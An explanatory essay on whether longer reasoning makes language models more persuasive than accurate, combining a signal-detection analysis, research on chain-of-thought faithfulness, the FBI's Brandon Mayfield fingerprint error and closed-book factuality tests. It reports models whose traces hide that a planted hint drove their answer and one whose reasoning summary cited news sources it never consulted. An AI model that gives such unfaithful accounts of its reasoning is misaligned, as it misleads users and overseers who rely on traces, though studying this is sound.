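# When extended reasoning makes a model more persuasive without making it more accurate

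## What does it mean for reasoning to persuade without informing?

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out intermediate reasoning before it answers. Developers build models this way because the extra reasoning often improves the answer. People can also read the reasoning when deciding whether to believe the answer, and it may not affect belief and accuracy equally. One hypothesis is that longer reasoning raises a model's chance of being believed faster than its chance of being right. Similarly, a forensic examiner who elaborates on an early mistake can make it harder to undo.

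### The texts and their readers

A reasoning model produces a reasoning trace, also known as a chain of thought, before its answer. Anthropic's *Thinking*, a documentation page for its Claude models, describes traces in which Claude restates the question, tries approaches, checks intermediate results and drops the paths that fail. In the page's example, Claude finds the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462 through three divisions (1071 = 2 × 462 + 147, 462 = 3 × 147 + 21, 147 = 7 × 21) and arrives at 21. The final message, which follows the trace, sets out the same method under a heading. Most traces are much longer. OpenAI reports that its own models' traces range from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens per answer.

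A thinking budget is the amount of reasoning that a model may or must do before it answers. Anthropic's 2025 documentation page *extended thinking* defined it as a maximum number of tokens and noted that Claude might not use all of a large budget. The newest Claude models do not accept a token figure, so developers choose an effort level instead. OpenAI offers a similar scale, which runs from "none" to "max" depending on the model. In current products, "thinking longer" usually means a higher effort setting, and the length of the trace still varies with the difficulty of the question.

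Outsiders rarely see the raw trace of a leading commercial model. Anthropic and OpenAI withhold it from developers who build on their models and offer a shortened version, called a reasoning summary, instead. At Anthropic, a different model writes the summary, and the newer Claude models return one only if the developer asks. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download, shows its raw trace.

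A post-hoc explanation is a justification that a model writes after the answer has been fixed, for instance when a user asks a chatbot why it gave its reply. A different model from the one that answered can also write it. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) had one DeepSeek model write arguments for answers that another had produced.

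Users read reasoning traces when they lack the time or knowledge to check an answer themselves, and human evaluators read them when they grade a model's work. Increasingly, the reader is another language model. Judge models mark answers correct or incorrect, and *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers now also use them to diagnose errors in traces and score individual steps during training. Researchers also rely on traces in their own work. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026, revised from a 2025 preprint) examined 1,000 papers on chain-of-thought reasoning and found that 21.7% based a method or a safety argument on the assumption that the trace is a true account of the model's computation. Among the medical papers, 14 out of 35 did so.

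### The hypothesis as a comparison of rates

Three quantities are enough to state the hypothesis exactly. Let A be the model's accuracy, the share of its answers that are correct. Let c be the acceptance of correct answers, the share of correct answers that the reader believes, and let w be the acceptance of wrong answers, the share of wrong answers that the reader believes. Suppose for simplicity that the model answers every question. Out of all its answers, the reader then accepts a fraction Ac that is correct and a fraction (1 − A)w that is wrong, which gives:

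share of accepted answers that are wrong = (1 − A)w / (Ac + (1 − A)w)

Palod and colleagues call this share "false trust". The following invented figures show what it can hide. A reader sees 1,000 answers from a model before and after its developer lets it reason for longer.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (A) | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| Acceptance of correct answers (c) | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Acceptance of wrong answers (w) | 0.50 | 0.70 |
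| Correct answers accepted | 420 | 527 |
| Correct answers rejected | 180 | 93 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 200 | 266 |
| Wrong answers rejected | 200 | 114 |
| Wrong share of accepted answers | about 32% | about 34% |

The model's accuracy rose by two percentage points, but the share of all answers that the reader accepts rose by seventeen, from 62% to 79%, and the reader now believes 66 more wrong answers than before. If w, the share of wrong answers that the reader accepts, had stayed the same, the improved model would have reduced the number of wrong answers accepted from 200 to 190. At the new w, the model would need an accuracy of about 71% to keep that number at 200. The number rises whenever w grows by a larger factor than the error rate shrinks. Here w grew by a factor of 1.4, while the error rate shrank by a factor of only 1.05.

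The share of accepted answers that are wrong hardly changes, because it depends on c and w only through their ratio. The odds that an accepted answer is wrong are (1 − A)/A × w/c. Someone who believes a random tenth of the model's answers and someone who believes all of them both have w equal to c, so for both the wrong share is the model's error rate. An evaluator who reports only this share can therefore miss a large increase in the number of errors people act on.

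Counting accepted errors has a weakness too, since it ignores rejections of correct answers, which fell from 180 to 93. If both kinds of mistake count equally, the reader made 380 before and makes 359 now, a small improvement. But the reader now rejects 87 fewer correct answers and accepts 66 more wrong ones, so the change is harmful overall if accepting a wrong answer is more than about 1.3 times as bad as rejecting a correct one. It easily could be in medicine or law, though probably not in a search for restaurant ideas.

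Longer reasoning would also be better on balance if it raised accuracy enough. If accuracy rose from 60% to 90%, even a reader who believed every answer would accept only 100 wrong answers in 1,000, half the original number. So whether the hypothesis holds depends on the task and the reader, and it can hold for obscure factual questions but fail for school mathematics.

### More willing to believe, or better at telling

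In the example, c and w rose together. This can happen when a reader becomes more willing to believe answers without getting better at telling which ones are right. Signal detection theory separates that willingness from the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids* (2020), a paper on warning systems, dates the theory to the 1940s and describes it as a way to model decisions based on a noisy measurement. For a reader of model answers, the measurement is an impression of how likely an answer is to be right. Impressions of correct answers form a bell curve around one average, and impressions of wrong answers form a bell curve around another, normally lower, average. The reader accepts every answer whose impression is above some threshold.

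Discrimination, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the two averages, in standard deviations:

d′ = z(c) − z(w)

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(0.50) is 0, z(0.70) is about 0.524 and z(0.85) is about 1.036. d′ was 0.524 − 0, or about 0.52, before the longer reasoning and 1.036 − 0.524, or about 0.51, afterwards. Shown one correct and one wrong answer side by side, this reader would pick the correct one about 64% of the time both before and after. The change is in the threshold, which dropped by roughly half a standard deviation.

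If the reasoning had informed the reader, c might have risen only to 0.80 while w fell to 0.40, with accuracy still at 0.62. Then d′ would roughly double, to 1.09. The reader would accept 152 wrong answers, fewer than at the start, and the share of accepted answers that are wrong would drop to about 23%. Reasoning persuades without informing when c and w both rise and d′ stays the same. Palod and colleagues call explanations "persuasive but not informative" when they raise acceptance whether or not the answer is correct.

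*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) applies the same framework to people who receive recommendations from AI systems. It treats following correct advice as a hit and following incorrect advice as a false alarm, and it measures the general tendency to accept or reject advice separately from discrimination (d′). When an AI system is much more accurate than the person it advises, the paper's model predicts that the person will often do better by accepting more advice, even with poor discrimination. Greater willingness to believe is therefore a fault only when it exceeds what the AI system's accuracy justifies.

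Subtracting w from c can make a reader look like a worse judge because percentages bunch together as they approach 100. This bunching accounts for much of the fall from 0.20 to 0.15 in the worked example, and z corrects for it. The correction assumes that the two bell curves have the same width, which a single pair of rates cannot test, so a small change in d′ deserves little weight. The measure also cannot be calculated for a reader who accepts every correct answer, since z(1) is infinite. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), a study of whether people can tell AI teammates from human ones, avoids this problem by adding 0.5 to the number of hits and 1 to the number of cases, and doing the same for false alarms.

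### Three questions that often run together

Longer reasoning can act on A, on c and on w, and it does so by different routes.

*Does thinking longer change the answer?* This question is about A. A researcher can test it without readers by giving the same model the same questions at several effort levels and grading the answers.

A model might write a fuller or more confident reply after a long reasoning trace than after a short one, even if its answer is the same. If a product hides the trace, the reasoning can reach the reader only through the reply. The reply can also differ from the trace in what it discloses. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave 12 open-weight reasoning models multiple-choice questions with planted hints. A keyword search found an acknowledgement of the hint in about 87.5% of the traces but only about 28.6% of the final replies. Someone who read only the reply would often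 have missed an acknowledgement that appeared in the trace.

To find out whether displaying the trace changes the reader, an experimenter has to keep the answers fixed and vary only what people see next to them. Chen, Gao and Liang (2025) did this in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, showing each group no reasoning, brief reasoning or extensive reasoning. Any difference in c or w between the groups then comes from the display.

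Comparing a reasoning model with an ordinary chatbot in everyday use changes all of these at once. If people trust the reasoning model more, its answers may be better, its replies may be more polished, or the visible trace may have impressed them. The wrong answers that survive longer thinking are also unlikely to be a random sample of the earlier ones. If the extra reasoning removes careless slips and leaves errors that would look plausible to anyone, w will rise even though no reader has become more credulous. Showing people the same set of answers with and without the reasoning rules out this explanation, unlike a before-and-after comparison such as the worked example.

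### Why a trace need not report how the answer was reached

A reader might give weight to a trace for two different reasons. The trace may contain an argument that the reader can check, like the three divisions above, and a sound argument supports its conclusion wherever it came from. Or the reader may treat the trace as a record of the model's process and infer that the answer is probably right because the model considered alternatives and checked its work twice. The second reason depends on the trace being faithful. Barez and colleagues count a trace as faithful if it identifies the causally important factors behind the answer and correctly describes how they fit together, even if it leaves out minor computations.

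Much of the evidence against the faithfulness of reasoning traces comes from experiments with planted hints. The experimenter adds a hint to the question, such as a statement that the answer is C, and checks whether the trace mentions the hint in cases where it changed the model's answer. Barez and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment of this kind in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. They also describe a trigonometry problem with the hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote what looked like an ordinary derivation ending at 4, but researchers who traced its internal computations found that it had worked backwards from the hint, producing an intermediate value of 0.8 because that would lead to 4.

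Researchers have not settled how common this is. Young found acknowledgement rates from 39.7% to 89.9% across the 12 models, and training method and model family predicted the rate better than size did. Barez and colleagues themselves cite a warning that hint tests can overstate the problem. They also discuss the view that on hard problems a model needs the written steps to reach the answer, which makes the trace part of the computation. That view seems right for at least some tasks, but it does not help a reader who has only one trace and cannot tell whether the model needed those steps.

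Even when a reasoning trace contributes to the answer, it can be hard to tell from reading it which steps mattered. Du and colleagues measured the effect of each step by restarting a model many times from successive points in its own reasoning and counting how often it reached the same final answer. In one geometry solution, two steps in which the model went back to look for an error read almost alike, but only one made a difference. In that step, the model found a sign error in the placement of a point, which raised its chance of reaching the correct answer from about 52% to about 94%. Capable judge models that read such traces identified the important steps better than a simple baseline, but scored well below the maximum possible given the noise in the measurements.

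An unfaithful explanation can accompany a correct answer. In an example that Barez and colleagues discuss, a model might reach a correct diagnosis by matching the case to similar ones in its training data, then explain it with textbook medicine. A doctor can check that explanation and benefit from it, but a patient who can't check it is left only with an impression of careful reasoning, which the explanation would have given even if the diagnosis had been wrong.

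## How can a forensic examiner's elaboration entrench an early error?

An examiner who adds detail to a mistaken conclusion creates a record that looks like evidence for it. Such records are hard to study because in most criminal cases nobody learns the truth independently. In 2004, however, the US Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) attributed a fingerprint to the wrong person, and the print's true source was later identified. Investigators could then check each feature that the FBI's examiners had marked.

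On 11 March 2004, bombs on commuter trains in Madrid killed about 200 people. Spanish police found a bag of detonators in a stolen van near one of the stations and asked other countries for help with the fingerprints on it. The FBI Laboratory attributed one print to Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon, and agents arrested him on 6 May. Two weeks later the Spanish police traced the print to an Algerian national, Ouhnane Daoud, and a court released Mayfield. *A Review of the FBI's Handling of the Brandon Mayfield Case* (2006), by the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General, reconstructs these events.

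### A near match from a search of millions

A latent print, the fingerprint left at a crime scene, is often partial and blurred. An examiner compares it with a known print, taken deliberately from a person's finger. Examiners mainly compare "points", the places where a ridge of skin ends or splits in two. They also use much smaller features, called Level 3 details, such as pores and the shapes of ridge edges. They are supposed to analyse the latent print by itself before comparing it with a known one, and a second examiner then verifies any identification.

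Terry Green, a supervisor in the FBI's fingerprint unit, marked seven points on the latent print and searched computer databases holding the prints of more than 47 million people. One search returned 20 candidates, and Mayfield's print ranked fourth. Green concluded that it matched and, as was normal practice, stopped comparing the others. John Massey, a retired examiner on contract, verified the identification on 19 March. Michael Wieners, a unit chief, reviewed it and agreed.

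The examiners did not know that Mayfield was a Muslim when they identified him, though his lawyers later alleged that his religion had influenced them. Green did not have the candidate's name when he reached his conclusion. The record he then looked up gave Mayfield's name and showed that he had been arrested and that the army had taken his fingerprints.

A real resemblance first misled Green. Within days he had charted 15 points that the latent print and Mayfield's print seemed to share. *Office of the Inspector General's Assessment of the Causes of the Fingerprint Misidentification*, the review's chapter on causes, reports that other FBI examiners later used ten of those points to identify Daoud. The ten points had roughly the same positions and directions on both men's fingers, with the same number of ridges between them. The investigators found no systematic study of how rare this is,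 but published anecdotes described at most eight or nine such points.

The computer search made such a coincidence more likely, because a program that ranks millions of prints by similarity will find the closest wrong print as well as the right one. Daoud's print was not in the database. One examiner who had spent 14 years on a board that investigated mistaken identifications recalled 25 to 30 of them, all but one of which had begun with a computer search.

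### Working backwards from the known print

Daoud's finger had no ridge ending or split at the other five of Green's 15 points. Two were at the outer edge of the latent print, where Green thought ridges ended but they continued beyond it. A third was a gap in a ridge that had printed incompletely, and the last two were very unclear. None was among the seven points Green had marked for the search, and the Office of the Inspector General found little or no support for them in the latent print considered alone. It concluded that Green had seen them in Mayfield's print and then read them into the blurred latent print.

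Green also changed five of the seven markings he had made for the search, each time bringing the marking closer to Mayfield's print. He had made the original seven before he saw that print, so they are the best record of what he saw in the latent print when nothing could have suggested an answer to him. Comparing the original and changed readings with Daoud's finger shows which were correct.

| Point on Green's chart | Before he saw Mayfield's print | Afterwards | Daoud's finger |
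|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Ridge ends | Ridge ends | Ridge splits |
| 3 | Ridge ends | Ridge ends | Ridge splits |
| 4 | Ridge splits | Ridge ends | Ridge splits |
| 5 | Ridge splits | Ridge ends | Ridge ends |
| 12 | Ridge splits | Ridge ends | Ridge splits |
| 13 | Ridge ends | Ridge splits | Ridge ends |
| Seventh search point | Ridge ends | Ridge ends, one ridge lower | Agrees with the first marking |

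Four of the seven original markings agreed with Daoud's finger. After the comparison, only one did.

Green told the investigators that he always ignored his search markings at the comparison stage and looked at the latent print afresh. FBI rules did not forbid this or require him to record what he had seen beforehand, so he never had to ask why his first reading had been wrong. If Green had taken the added points from Mayfield's print, they were almost certain to agree with it, yet on the chart they looked just like the ten that reflected a real similarity. FBI policy required a supervisor's written approval for totals below 12, and the added points took the total past that number. The investigators doubted that this mattered much, since the supervisor would probably have been Wieners.

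The same thing happened with the Level 3 details. Green looked for them only after he had begun comparing the two prints, and he marked five areas of agreement. Wieners found one of them, a pair of tiny dots between ridges, "very persuasive". The dots appeared in the army's rolled print of Mayfield's finger, but not in a flat impression made the same day or in the prints taken at his arrest. None of the Level 3 details corresponded to anything on Daoud's finger. The latent print also contained many other small shapes that did not agree with Mayfield's prints. The examiners apparently dismissed those as distortion, but they should have applied the same standard of clarity to the details that seemed to match.

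### Explaining away the differences

The upper left part of the latent print had clear features that Mayfield's prints lacked. Under the FBI's "one discrepancy rule", a single difference ruled out an identification unless the examiner had a valid explanation for it. The examiners explained the difference as a "double touch", meaning that this part of the print came from a separate contact with the bag, perhaps by a different finger or person. Wieners recalled that the area had given him "heartburn from the get-go", but he accepted the explanation.

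A double touch usually leaves signs where the two impressions meet, such as crossed, misaligned or unusually thick ridges. The only sign here was a gap, and the ridge flow and pressure looked consistent on both sides of it. Two touches could have left this print only if the second happened to line up with the first. Another FBI examiner who looked at the print informally did not think it showed a separate touch, but he didn't have time to study it and returned it to Green.

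Two of the charted points were also farther apart in the latent print (1.52 millimetres) than in Mayfield's (1.09 millimetres). Green attributed such discrepancies to the finger slipping or twisting on the bag. But slipping or twisting could not adequately explain why, along roughly the same direction, one distance was longer in the latent print than in Mayfield's and another was shorter.

The Office of the Inspector General judged that each explanation was plausible on its own, but that together they required too many rationalizations. For example, if five independent explanations each have an 80% chance of being true, the chance that all five are true is about 33%. Green nevertheless approved a description of the match as a "100% identification".

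The evidence about these explanations is weaker than the evidence about the points, which comes from search markings and charts made in March 2004. FBI examiners did not have to write down differences or their reasons for discounting them, so the investigators relied on interviews held after everyone knew of the error. Green and Wieners may have worked out some of the explanations in hindsight.

### What happened when the Spanish police disagreed

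On 13 April the Spanish police reported that their own comparison of the prints was negative. Two days later, FBI Laboratory staff told the bureau's counterterrorism division that they were "absolutely confident" in the identification. They had not asked the Spanish examiners for their reasons. Green then made new charts that cited seven Level 3 details instead of the earlier five.

Wieners travelled to Madrid on 21 April to explain the FBI's position, and he heavily emphasized the Level 3 details. He later told a federal prosecutor that the Spanish examiners' failure to consider them showed they had less expertise. The affidavit the FBI submitted to obtain Mayfield's arrest also cited Level 3 details to explain the disagreement. The FBI was now using features that Green had misread in a blurred print as a reason to discount the people who rejected the match.

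The Office of the Inspector General also blamed the laboratory's excessive faith in its own examiners for the failure to correct the error. By April the examiners also knew that Mayfield was a Muslim and had represented a convicted terrorist, and the Office thought this probably contributed to the failure to reconsider. Wieners admitted that the laboratory might have been more sceptical if the suspect had been someone like the "Maytag Repairman", a harmless character from American advertising.

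It is hard to say how much the elaboration contributed to the original error. Kenneth Moses, a court-appointed fingerprint expert who reviewed the match, also attributed the print to Mayfield. He said that eight shared points had moved him towards the FBI's view and that many American laboratories are comfortable with eight. By that standard, the ten points that reflected a real resemblance might have been enough to produce the mistake. But Green reportedly told a colleague at the time that he needed the Level 3 details to make the identification. The added detail may have helped create the error, but its role in defending the error is much better documented.

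### Bias cascades and bias snowballs

Itiel Dror, a cognitive scientist who studies forensic work, distinguishes two ways bias can spread through an investigation. In one, the bias cascade, irrelevant information passes from one stage to the next. *The Bias Snowball and the Bias Cascade Effects* (2017), by Dror, Morgan and colleagues, gives the example of an investigator who collects evidence at a crime scene and later analyses it in the laboratory. Irrelevant information the investigator learned at the scene, such as a detective's theory, can influence the analysis.

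A bias snowball grows because people already affected by the bias influence others. Suppose an examiner studying a bite mark learns that DNA from the same spot matches the suspect. The examiner may then be readier to see a match in the bite mark. A jury that hears both results will count the DNA twice, once directly and once through the bite mark. If, for example, the DNA result multiplies the odds of guilt by ten and the bite-mark opinion only repeats it, jurors who treat the two as independent will multiply the odds by 100.

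In *Biased and Biasing*, Dror (2025) extends the ideas of bias cascade and bias snowball from forensic laboratories to the whole justice system. In a cascade, a bias X affects person A and then passes unchanged to B, C and D. In a snowball, each person adds to the bias, so B is exposed to X and A's bias, and C to X and the biases of both A and B. Influence can also run backwards, as when prosecutors press an examiner to reconsider a conclusion or reword a report. Dror compares the stages of a case to slices of Swiss cheese, a standard image in accident research. Independent slices should stop most errors because their holes rarely line up. A cascade lines up the holes, while a snowball gains enough force to break through where there is no hole. Dror supports the snowball with hypothetical examples and research on false confessions, but does not measure how much a bias grows from one stage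 to the next.

The Mayfield case only partly fits these terms. Dror counts a verification as a cascade when the verifier already knows the first examiner's answer, and Wieners said that knowing Green's and Massey's conclusions had biased his own review. Several members of an international panel convened by the FBI thought that knowing Green's conclusion had also tainted Massey's verification. The Office of the Inspector General found too little evidence to agree, partly because Massey had declined to be interviewed. Green's circular reasoning needed no second person, and Dror treats it separately, as a bias that arises when a suspect's fingerprint or DNA profile guides how an examiner reads the evidence.

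### Experiments on exposure to context

The best-known experiment in this field, *Contextual information renders experts vulnerable to making erroneous identifications* (Dror, Charlton and Péron, 2006), took its cover story from the Mayfield case. The researchers recruited five fingerprint examiners with an average of 17 years' experience, who agreed to be tested at an unannounced time in the next 12 months. For each examiner, the researchers then took from the archives a pair of prints that the examiner had judged a clear match in a real case about five years earlier. Two other experts, who knew nothing of the study, confirmed that all five pairs matched.

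A colleague gave each examiner the old pair as though it were ordinary work and said it was the pair the FBI had wrongly matched in the Madrid case. The examiners were told to ignore this background and judge only the prints, and they had no time limit. One examiner again called the pair a match. Three now said the prints definitely did not match, and one said there was too little information to decide.

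Five people is a very small sample. The researchers replied that even if they had tested 50 people and none of the other 45 had changed their minds, about 10% of examiners would still have been susceptible. That argument is weak, because examiners also change their minds without any prompting. Kassin, Dror and Kukucka (2013) cite research in which examiners who saw the same prints twice reached a different conclusion about 10% of the time.

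A better reply is to compare the result with that base rate. If each examiner had a 10% chance of changing an old decision, at least four out of five would do so by chance only about once in 2,200 tries. Even if each had a 30% chance, it would happen only about 3% of the time. Chance is therefore a poor explanation, though the study cannot show how large the effect is in general. The cover story, that the match was a famous mistake, was also unusually strong.

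In a second study, Dror and Charlton gave six examiners eight pairs of prints each and used more ordinary information. As *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* recounts, the examiners changed 17% of their own earlier judgements after hearing that the suspect had confessed or had a verified alibi. This effect is much smaller than four out of five and is probably a better guide to everyday casework.

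*The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions* cites a systematic review by Cooper and Meterko of 29 studies in 14 forensic disciplines. Among the studies of practitioners and trainees, information about the suspect or the crime affected conclusions in nine of the 11 that tested it. Knowledge of an earlier decision did so in all four studies that tested it, and so did the way examiners received known samples from suspects. Two of the 29 studies were too flawed for their evidence to be usable. These counts also don't measure the size of the effect.

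The Open University's *CSI*, a commentary by psychologists on this research, calls the case against context premature because some studies had very few participants, no control group or no measure of accuracy, and because a judgement influenced by context is not necessarily wrong. The last point is sound, since a confession is often true and an examiner who leans towards it may be right more often. But the examiner's report then adds less to the confession than a court will assume, which is Dror's complaint about double counting. The objection about accuracy does not apply to the experiment with five examiners, because independent experts had confirmed the matches.

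In all these experiments on case information and earlier decisions, examiners' conclusions changed after they learned something from outside the evidence. None of the experiments described here varied how much an examiner wrote, charted or explained. The studies of how examiners receive known samples come closest to Green's mistake, since he worked backwards from a known print, but they too varied what examiners saw and when. The 2006 paper presents the Mayfield case as an example of misleading context and mentions that the suspect was a Muslim. The Inspector General's findings, published in March of that year, do not support that reading of the first identification.

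### How often examiners make false matches

Large tests suggest that false matches are rare. In *Accuracy and Reliability of Forensic Latent Fingerprint Decisions* (2011), Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues gave 169 examiners about 100 pairs of prints each. Examiners wrongly declared a match in six of the 4,083 comparisons (about 0.1%) where the prints came from different people and the latent print was good enough to use. They wrongly ruled out a true match 7.5% of the time. Many of the non-matching pairs came from computer searches for similar prints, so easy comparisons don't explain the low rate of false matches.

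This is strong evidence that examiners seldom make Green's mistake when they work alone on an unfamiliar pair. It is weaker evidence of what happens once someone has made it. The participants knew they were in a study, and they had no suspect, earlier conclusion or colleague's chart to look at. No two of them made the same false match, whereas three FBI examiners and Moses all made the same one in the Mayfield case. Everyone after Green knew that someone had already declared a match. The unusual similarity of the two men's prints must account for part of the four examiners' agreement, but nobody can say how much.

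The cover story in the 2006 experiment pushed examiners away from declaring a match, and the test results show that they already err more often in that direction. Persuading them to declare a false match may be considerably harder.

### What explaining does to belief

More direct evidence on elaboration comes from social psychology. In *Social Explanation and Social Expectation* (1977), Ross, Lepper and colleagues asked people to read a psychiatric patient's case history and then explain why an event such as a suicide might have occurred later in the patient's life. Those who had explained an event rated it as more likely than those who had not, even when they had known from the start that it was hypothetical. Psychologists call this the explanation effect.

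Beliefs can also outlast the evidence for them, which psychologists call belief perseverance. Anderson, Lepper and Ross studied it in *Perseverance of Social Theories* (1980). Participants read about a successful firefighter and an unsuccessful one. The successful firefighter took risks in some participants' version and was cautious in others'. The researchers then revealed that they had invented both cases. Participants still tended to believe whichever link between risk-taking and success they had read about, especially if they had written an explanation of it.

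A likely reason is that an explanation draws on what the person already believes. Someone who reasons that cautious firefighters think more clearly under pressure still finds this plausible after learning that the cases were fictitious. Green's charts may have worked similarly. By the time the Spanish police objected, the identification no longer depended only on the ten points he had first noticed.

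The participants in these experiments were mostly students who knew little about the questions and had nothing at stake. An examiner has training, a procedure and a reputation to protect, which could weaken or strengthen the effect. But unlike the Mayfield case, the experiments had a comparison group that did no explaining. The researchers also chose which claim each person would explain, so the rise in belief cannot be due to the claim being true.

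One-sidedness seems to matter more than effort. In *Considering the Opposite* (1984), Lord, Lepper and Preston found that people judged evidence more evenly when they asked themselves whether they would have accepted the same study if its results had gone the other way. Telling people to be as fair as possible did not help. Green could similarly have asked whether he would have counted a difference against the match in the blurred areas where he found agreement.

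In these experiments, the people whose beliefs changed had written the explanations themselves, but the judge who approved Mayfield's arrest had only the FBI's affidavit to go on. It cited 15 points of agreement, five of which did not exist.

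## Does longer reasoning make a model's factual answers more accurate?

Extra reasoning clearly helps a model when the question contains everything the model needs, unlike the details that Green added to his charts, which made the fingerprint identification no more accurate. In *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Jiang and Zhai (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-5.4 shuffled statements about people standing in a line, such as "Amy is in front of Bob", and asked whether the person at one end was in front of the person at the other. The lines had between 4 and 1,024 people, and a guess would be right half the time.

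| Reasoning effort | Average reasoning (tokens) | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 77.1% |
| Low | 1,014 | 97.7% |
| Medium | 1,641 | 99.4% |
| High | 2,052 | 99.9% |

A token is about three quarters of an English word, so the increase from 77% to 98% took roughly 750 words of reasoning. In a separate test with 2,048 people, accuracy rose from 64.5% at low effort to 94.0% at high effort. But accuracy at high effort was only 65.0% after the researchers reshuffled the statements and reversed some of them ("Bob is behind Amy").

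If a model did not learn a stranger's birthday in training, rereading the question will not supply the date.

### Fourteen models without a search engine

Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, gave 14 reasoning models three closed-book tests, which models take without search or other tools. SimpleQA covers obscure single facts, such as who received a particular engineering award in 2010. FACTS Parametric has questions that interest ordinary users, such as one about the highest hockey stadium in India. FRAMES has questions that require combining facts, such as which Pink Floyd album came out in the year Picasso died.

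The researchers lengthened the reasoning in three ways, depending on the controls each model had. They raised the effort setting of six models, five from OpenAI and one from xAI. They gave larger thinking budgets to Claude Sonnet 4 and two Gemini 2.5 models. For five smaller open-weight models, they added the word "Wait" whenever the model was about to stop reasoning, up to 12 times.

Another model marked each reply as correct, incorrect or not attempted, and it disagreed with human markers in only two of 300 sampled cases. Accuracy is the share of all questions that a model answers correctly, and the hallucination ratio is the share it answers wrongly. The rest are abstentions, where the model declines to answer. The researchers told most of the models to answer only when sure and otherwise to write "I don't know". This instruction led GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4 to decline more than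 80% of the questions, so the researchers dropped it for those two.

Longer reasoning improved accuracy only slightly, if at all. o4-mini's reasoning grew more than eightfold between its lowest and highest effort, but its accuracy hardly changed on any of the tests. Claude Sonnet 4 gained less than two percentage points from nearly three times as much reasoning. On FRAMES, GPT-5 and gpt-oss-20b (an open-weight OpenAI model) gained three to five points between low and medium effort. They gained nothing more at high effort, although the length of their reasoning more than doubled again.

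The two Gemini models improved more, gaining over six points on SimpleQA as their budget grew from 256 to 1,024 tokens. The smallest budgets had cut their reasoning off midway. One FRAMES question asks who would have been prime minister when Princess Diana was ten if she had been born three years earlier. With 256 tokens, Gemini 2.5 Pro got as far as her new birth year, 1958, and answered Harold Macmillan. With 512 tokens, it went on to work out that she would have turned ten in 1968 and correctly answered Harold Wilson. Raising the budget from 1,024 to 2,048 tokens brought no further gain on SimpleQA.

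Several models gave more wrong answers when they reasoned longer. GPT-5 mini's hallucination ratio on SimpleQA rose by more than 15 points as its reasoning grew from about 300 to 3,300 tokens. The ratio rose by 9 points for GPT-5, 12 for o3-mini and 25 for gpt-oss-20b.

### From "I don't know" to a wrong answer

Every reply is correct, wrong or an abstention, so if accuracy stays level while wrong answers increase, abstentions must fall. Zhao and colleagues confirmed this by comparing replies to the same question. Of the SimpleQA questions that gpt-oss-20b answered wrongly at high effort but not at low effort, it had declined 95% at low effort and answered only 5% correctly. On the other two tests, it had declined more than 85% of such questions. Longer reasoning therefore seldom replaced a right answer with a wrong one, though this is partly because the tests are hard and a small model answers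 few of their questions correctly anyway.

For example, Gemini 2.5 Flash was asked the amount of the bond that released Jeffrey Epstein from a Florida jail in 2006. With 256 tokens, it planned a search of its memory, ran out of room and declined to answer. With 512 tokens, its reasoning summary described several news organisations as agreeing on $2 million, and the model gave that figure. The correct figure was $3,000. The model had no access to any news source, but its summary would have looked to a reader like corroboration.

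Two models, however, hallucinated less with longer reasoning. The hallucination ratio of xAI's Grok-3 mini fell by 4.4 points on SimpleQA, 8.0 on FACTS Parametric and 1.7 on FRAMES. The ratio of R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a small model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, fell by more than 12 points on SimpleQA and about 8 on each of the others. Most of the wrong answers that disappeared on SimpleQA were replaced by abstentions rather than correct answers (93.1% for Grok-3 mini and 88.8% for R1-Distill-Qwen-14B). Whether hallucinations rose or fell, longer reasoning mainly changed how often a model answered. Zhao and colleagues leave the cause of that change to future work.

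The amount of computation cannot be the whole cause, because the same researchers also used extra computation in a way that reduced hallucinations. They had five models answer each question up to 15 times separately and took a majority vote. Accuracy again barely changed for most of them, but the hallucination ratio fell for all five, by 8 points for GPT-5 mini and about 5 for o3-mini. Most of the reduction again came from abstentions. This is likely because separate guesses at an unknown date vary, so no single wrong date wins the vote. In one long trace, later steps can build on an early guess, and Zhao and colleagues found that wrong answers tended to appear earlier in longer traces.

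Abstentions matter to the hypothesis because a reader can't believe an answer the model doesn't give. The earlier worked example assumed that the model answers every question, but at low effort GPT-5 declined 43.7% of SimpleQA questions and answered 14.9% wrongly. A nine-point rise brings its wrong answers to about 24% of questions. A reader who accepts the same fraction of wrong answers as before will then accept about 60% more of them.

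### A little thinking compared with none

The flat results come from comparing more thinking with less. Zhao and colleagues also compared a little thinking with none, and often found large benefits. The table gives their SimpleQA results as percentages of all questions, with abstentions calculated from the other two figures.

| Model | Correct (without → with thinking) | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
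| GPT-5 | 20.1 → 41.4 | 24.5 → 14.9 | 55.4 → 43.7 |
| GPT-5 mini | 15.0 → 22.1 | 82.4 → 40.6 | 2.6 → 37.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.6 → 22.4 | 29.1 → 48.1 | 58.3 → 29.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 23.0 → 25.9 | 37.5 → 46.3 | 39.5 → 27.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.8 → 3.3 | 77.1 → 30.0 | 19.1 → 66.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | 4.0 → 3.4 | 48.6 → 33.1 | 47.4 → 63.5 |

GPT-5's accuracy doubled with an average of 477 tokens of reasoning. On FRAMES, which requires combining facts, its accuracy rose from 14.6% to 64.9%. Reasoning didn't help the two Qwen models answer SimpleQA questions correctly, but it made them decline to answer far more often.

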